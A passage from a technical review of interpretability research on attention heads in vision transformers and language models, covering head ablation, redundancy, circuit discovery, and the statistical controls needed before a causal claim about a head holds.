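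Some of the other results are hard to reconcile. *CIGMA* reports that the method raises accuracy on three standard datasets by 7.6 to 24.8 points and lowers reliance on the background by 79.5 to 88.1%. If the second figure refers to the ratio, which ended at about 0.07, the ratio must have started above 0.3. But when Maliha and Hougen removed the 16 heads in three separate groups, by depth, each removal slightly lowered accuracy, and the three reductions in the ratio added up to only 0.07. Heads in different layers might compensate for one another, as A and B do, or the two sets of results might have different baselines.

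### Interference and redundancy between heads

*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* classifies heads by their roles in a task and their relations to one another. Expert heads respond strongly to a property that matters for the task, such as letters or shapes. Collaborative heads attend to different parts of the same object, such as a dog's ears and eyes. Interfering heads attend to unrelated areas such as grass or trees, and redundant heads attend to overlapping regions.

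The experiment on interference used Waterbirds and a CLIP ViT-B/16 without any further training:

| Heads removed | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.04% | 76.60% |
| Random heads, mean of five trials | 49.90% ± 2.47 | 76.16% ± 1.26 |
| Selected heads | 60.12% | 83.32% |

The selected heads are apparently those classified as interfering. Removing them gave a worst-group accuracy about four standard deviations above the mean for removing random heads, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the table doesn't give the number of heads in either set, and the comparison is fair only if the sets are the same size. Gandelsman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed location heads from CLIP.

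Whether a head interferes depends on the images. In ordinary photographs, where birds have not been pasted onto mismatched backgrounds, water is good evidence for a water bird, so a head that carries information about the water may improve accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the selected heads interfere with this task. This differs from interference between heads, in which removing one head would change the effect of removing the other.

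To illustrate redundancy, the study removes a group of heads it considers redundant and compares visualisations of attention before and after. The visualisations hardly change, whereas removing the same number of random heads distorts them noticeably. The random heads are a good control, but removing heads that contribute nothing would also leave the visualisations almost unchanged. To show that heads are redundant and not useless, researchers also have to remove the heads that could replace them.

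The study captions each of the 48 heads in the last four layers, and 18 of these captions mention strong contrast or vivid colours. Three heads in the next-to-last layer have almost the same caption, about "vibrant and contrasting colors". These heads may be redundant, or the captions may be too coarse to show how they differ.

### Removing connections instead of heads

Ablating a head removes its output from every later component at once, though only one of them may depend on it. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) therefore remove individual connections in *Seeing Through Circuits*. Each connection runs from a head or MLP to a later attention layer, a later MLP or the final output. A ViT-B has about 2,000 of these connections, with 24 leaving each head in the first block and only two leaving each head in the last.

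To find the connections that a model needs to recognise zebras, for example, they take photographs of zebras and make copies in which a program has cut out the animal and filled the gap with plausible background. Write $x$ for an original photograph, $\tilde x$ for its edited copy and $r_u$ for the output of sender $u$. Receiver $v$ then gets

$$\mathrm{in}_v=\sum_u\big[i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big]$$

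where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for connections that the researchers keep and 0 for the others. They begin with all connections and test them one after another, dropping each one that has little effect on the score for "zebra". They call the remaining connections a circuit.

This is a form of resampling with an unusually well-matched replacement. The edited copy keeps the photograph's layout and background, so comparing the two isolates information about the object. The method therefore tends to miss connections that carry only background information, since their content is nearly the same in both versions.

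In a supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections recognised their class almost perfectly. Random circuits did much worse, and the best competing method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. The accuracy score includes only images of the target class, so a circuit that assigned every image to that class would score 100%. However, combining the circuits for two classes produces a circuit that can tell those classes apart, which suggests that the individual circuits do more than always give the same answer.

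A circuit like this is sufficient for a task, while ablating a head tests whether the head is necessary. If heads A and B are duplicates, either one is enough, so ablating just one causes no loss. A method that tests them in turn will drop whichever it tests first and keep the other. The intact model may therefore still use a head that is missing from the circuit.

Żukowska and colleagues suspect that redundancy of this kind is common. When they searched for circuits for the same class using different samples of photographs, the overlap between circuits (the shared connections as a fraction of all connections in either circuit) was 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of equal size share 75 to 89% of their connections. The differences might come from interchangeable connections, or from connections so close to the cut-off that a new sample of images changes whether they are included.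 If two sets of connections are interchangeable, a model should do well with either set removed but badly with both removed.

The circuits were also used to weaken typographic attacks on a CLIP ViT-B/32. The edit subtracts from each sender's output the direction in which added text changes it. Its strength was chosen so that attacks would succeed about 90% less often. At that strength, accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8% with the edit for large words, and from 57.1% to 49.9% with the edit for text along the image border. The same edit on an equal number of connections outside the circuit did not have this effect.

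Even edits in early layers weakened the attacks. The patch tokens could already contain the written word at that depth, before later heads copy it. Hufe and colleagues found little information about the word in the class token there, but their probes read only the class token.

### Whether a head has one function

A head can belong to the circuits for zebras and corgis through different connections, but all its connections carry the same output and differ only in which component receives it. Żukowska and colleagues also treat each attention layer as a single receiver to keep the search manageable, so their circuits don't show which head in that layer uses the information. The method can show that a head is involved in several tasks, but it can't separate the different information the head may output for each.

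In two photographs from Li and colleagues, removing head 9 of the last layer has opposite effects. In a picture of a person wearing sunglasses, the class token attends to the face through this head, and removing the head lowers the probability of the correct class, "sunglass". In a picture labelled "overskirt", the class token attends to a fence in the background through the same head, and removing the head raises the probability of the correct class. Two photographs are not enough to tell whether the head has several functions or a single one, such as attending to prominent objects, that helps only when the object matches the label.

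The most detailed evidence comes from a language model. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 on a wide range of text and concluded that a head's behaviour across all data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

Earlier research had found a head that helps the model calculate the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the parts of long words that the model has split, and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776" for 1776. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for these three behaviours, so they are unlikely to be the same. The label "years" was also too broad, because when the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

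Another head appears to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. It had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but a correct answer is just one case of such content, and none of the texts on which the head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. Its activity formed a continuous cloud without clusters. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one function, more general than its name suggests, but they are not fully convinced.

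A head with a narrow label can have either several unrelated behaviours or a single broader one. The CLIP head that one study called "counting" and another "numbers" could be an example of either. Researchers could collect the images that produce its largest outputs, from many different datasets, and check whether the outputs for groups of objects and for written digits form separate clusters. One head could represent both separately because, as Luger and colleagues point out, a head can write unrelated information in different directions, which later layers can distinguish, whereas a single neuron writes in only one direction.

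None of this proves that heads in image encoders behave the same way. But ViT researchers have based many of their labels on narrow data, such as ImageNet photographs or a short video of people, so these face the same risk.

Other research on language models suggests that a head's role also depends on the rest of the network. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al.) learns an adjustable gate for each head and uses the gates to classify heads as helping with a task, interfering with it or being irrelevant to it. In Llama 3 models, the paper found several small sets of heads that were each sufficient for a task, and a head's role depended on its interactions with other heads. A head may therefore be classified as irrelevant only because another head is already doing the same job.

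### The use of an incomplete label

A description of a head can predict its behaviour well on some inputs without covering everything the head does. Luger and colleagues studied one head they only partly understood, which seemed to attend from a place to something that didn't belong with it. They tested this idea on 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text, the pattern was often hard to recognise.

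Labels have been similarly useful in CLIP, where descriptions of location heads and text heads predicted which removals would make the model less sensitive to backgrounds or to misleading words, although nobody had established everything those heads do. In *Head pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) could suppress or strengthen a concept in models that generate text by editing about 1% of the heads, chosen for their connection to that concept.

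How complete a head's label has to be depends on its purpose. If the goal is to make a classifier less dependent on backgrounds, the label is good enough when removing the labelled heads reduces that dependence more than removing others and does little damage. Claiming that the edited model ignores backgrounds requires evidence that no other head can supply the same information. An incomplete label is also a poor guide to side effects. From the label "text", one can correctly predict that a CLIP model will read less well without its text heads, but not what else it will lose if those heads have undiscovered functions.

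### Controls for a causal claim

If removing a head changes a model's behaviour, the head has some causal effect on that behaviour. The claim that its effect is specific to backgrounds, faces or text requires three further controls:

1. Remove the same number of random heads from the same layers.
2. Remove heads together if they might do the same job.
3. Choose the heads on one set of images and measure the effect on another.

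Random heads from the whole network are a weaker control than random heads from the same layers as the selected heads, because layers differ so much. In the model that Li and colleagues studied, a random set that included head 4 or head 9 of the first layer would look extremely important. Five random sets are also too few, because the selected heads would have a larger effect than all five by chance one time in six. With 19 random sets, this would happen one time in 20. A single head in a ViT-B has only 11 others in its layer, so it would have the largest effect by chance one time in 12, and researchers would need to repeat the test in several models.

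Removing heads jointly requires many more model runs than removing them one at a time. With the method of Maliha and Hougen, scoring all 144 heads of a ViT-B individually would take 288 runs per image, and scoring every pair would take 20,592. Researchers can use attention maps to choose which pairs to test. In the model of Li and colleagues, the two heads that read from the patch above are an obvious choice. Researchers could remove both, then compare the result with removing the second-layer head and a random third-layer head. If each head compensates for the loss of the other, removing both should do considerably more harm.

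Testing on separate images matters because a search through many heads will find some that seem important by chance. Suppose that removing any one of 144 heads changes the model's answer on 40 of 1,000 images, and that each change is equally likely to correct an answer or to spoil one, so no head has a real effect on accuracy. The net change still has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40}\approx 6.3$ images, or 0.63 percentage points. The best-scoring of the 144 removals will therefore appear to raise accuracy by about 1.7 points, even though its expected gain on new images is zero.

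Maliha and Hougen followed this rule only in part. They chose heads using training images in their main experiments, but when they tested how many heads to remove, they scored the heads and measured accuracy on overlapping sets of images, so that test may overstate the benefit. The new images should also differ in any respect that could have influenced the choice of heads, such as the position of the added text in Hufe and colleagues' experiment.
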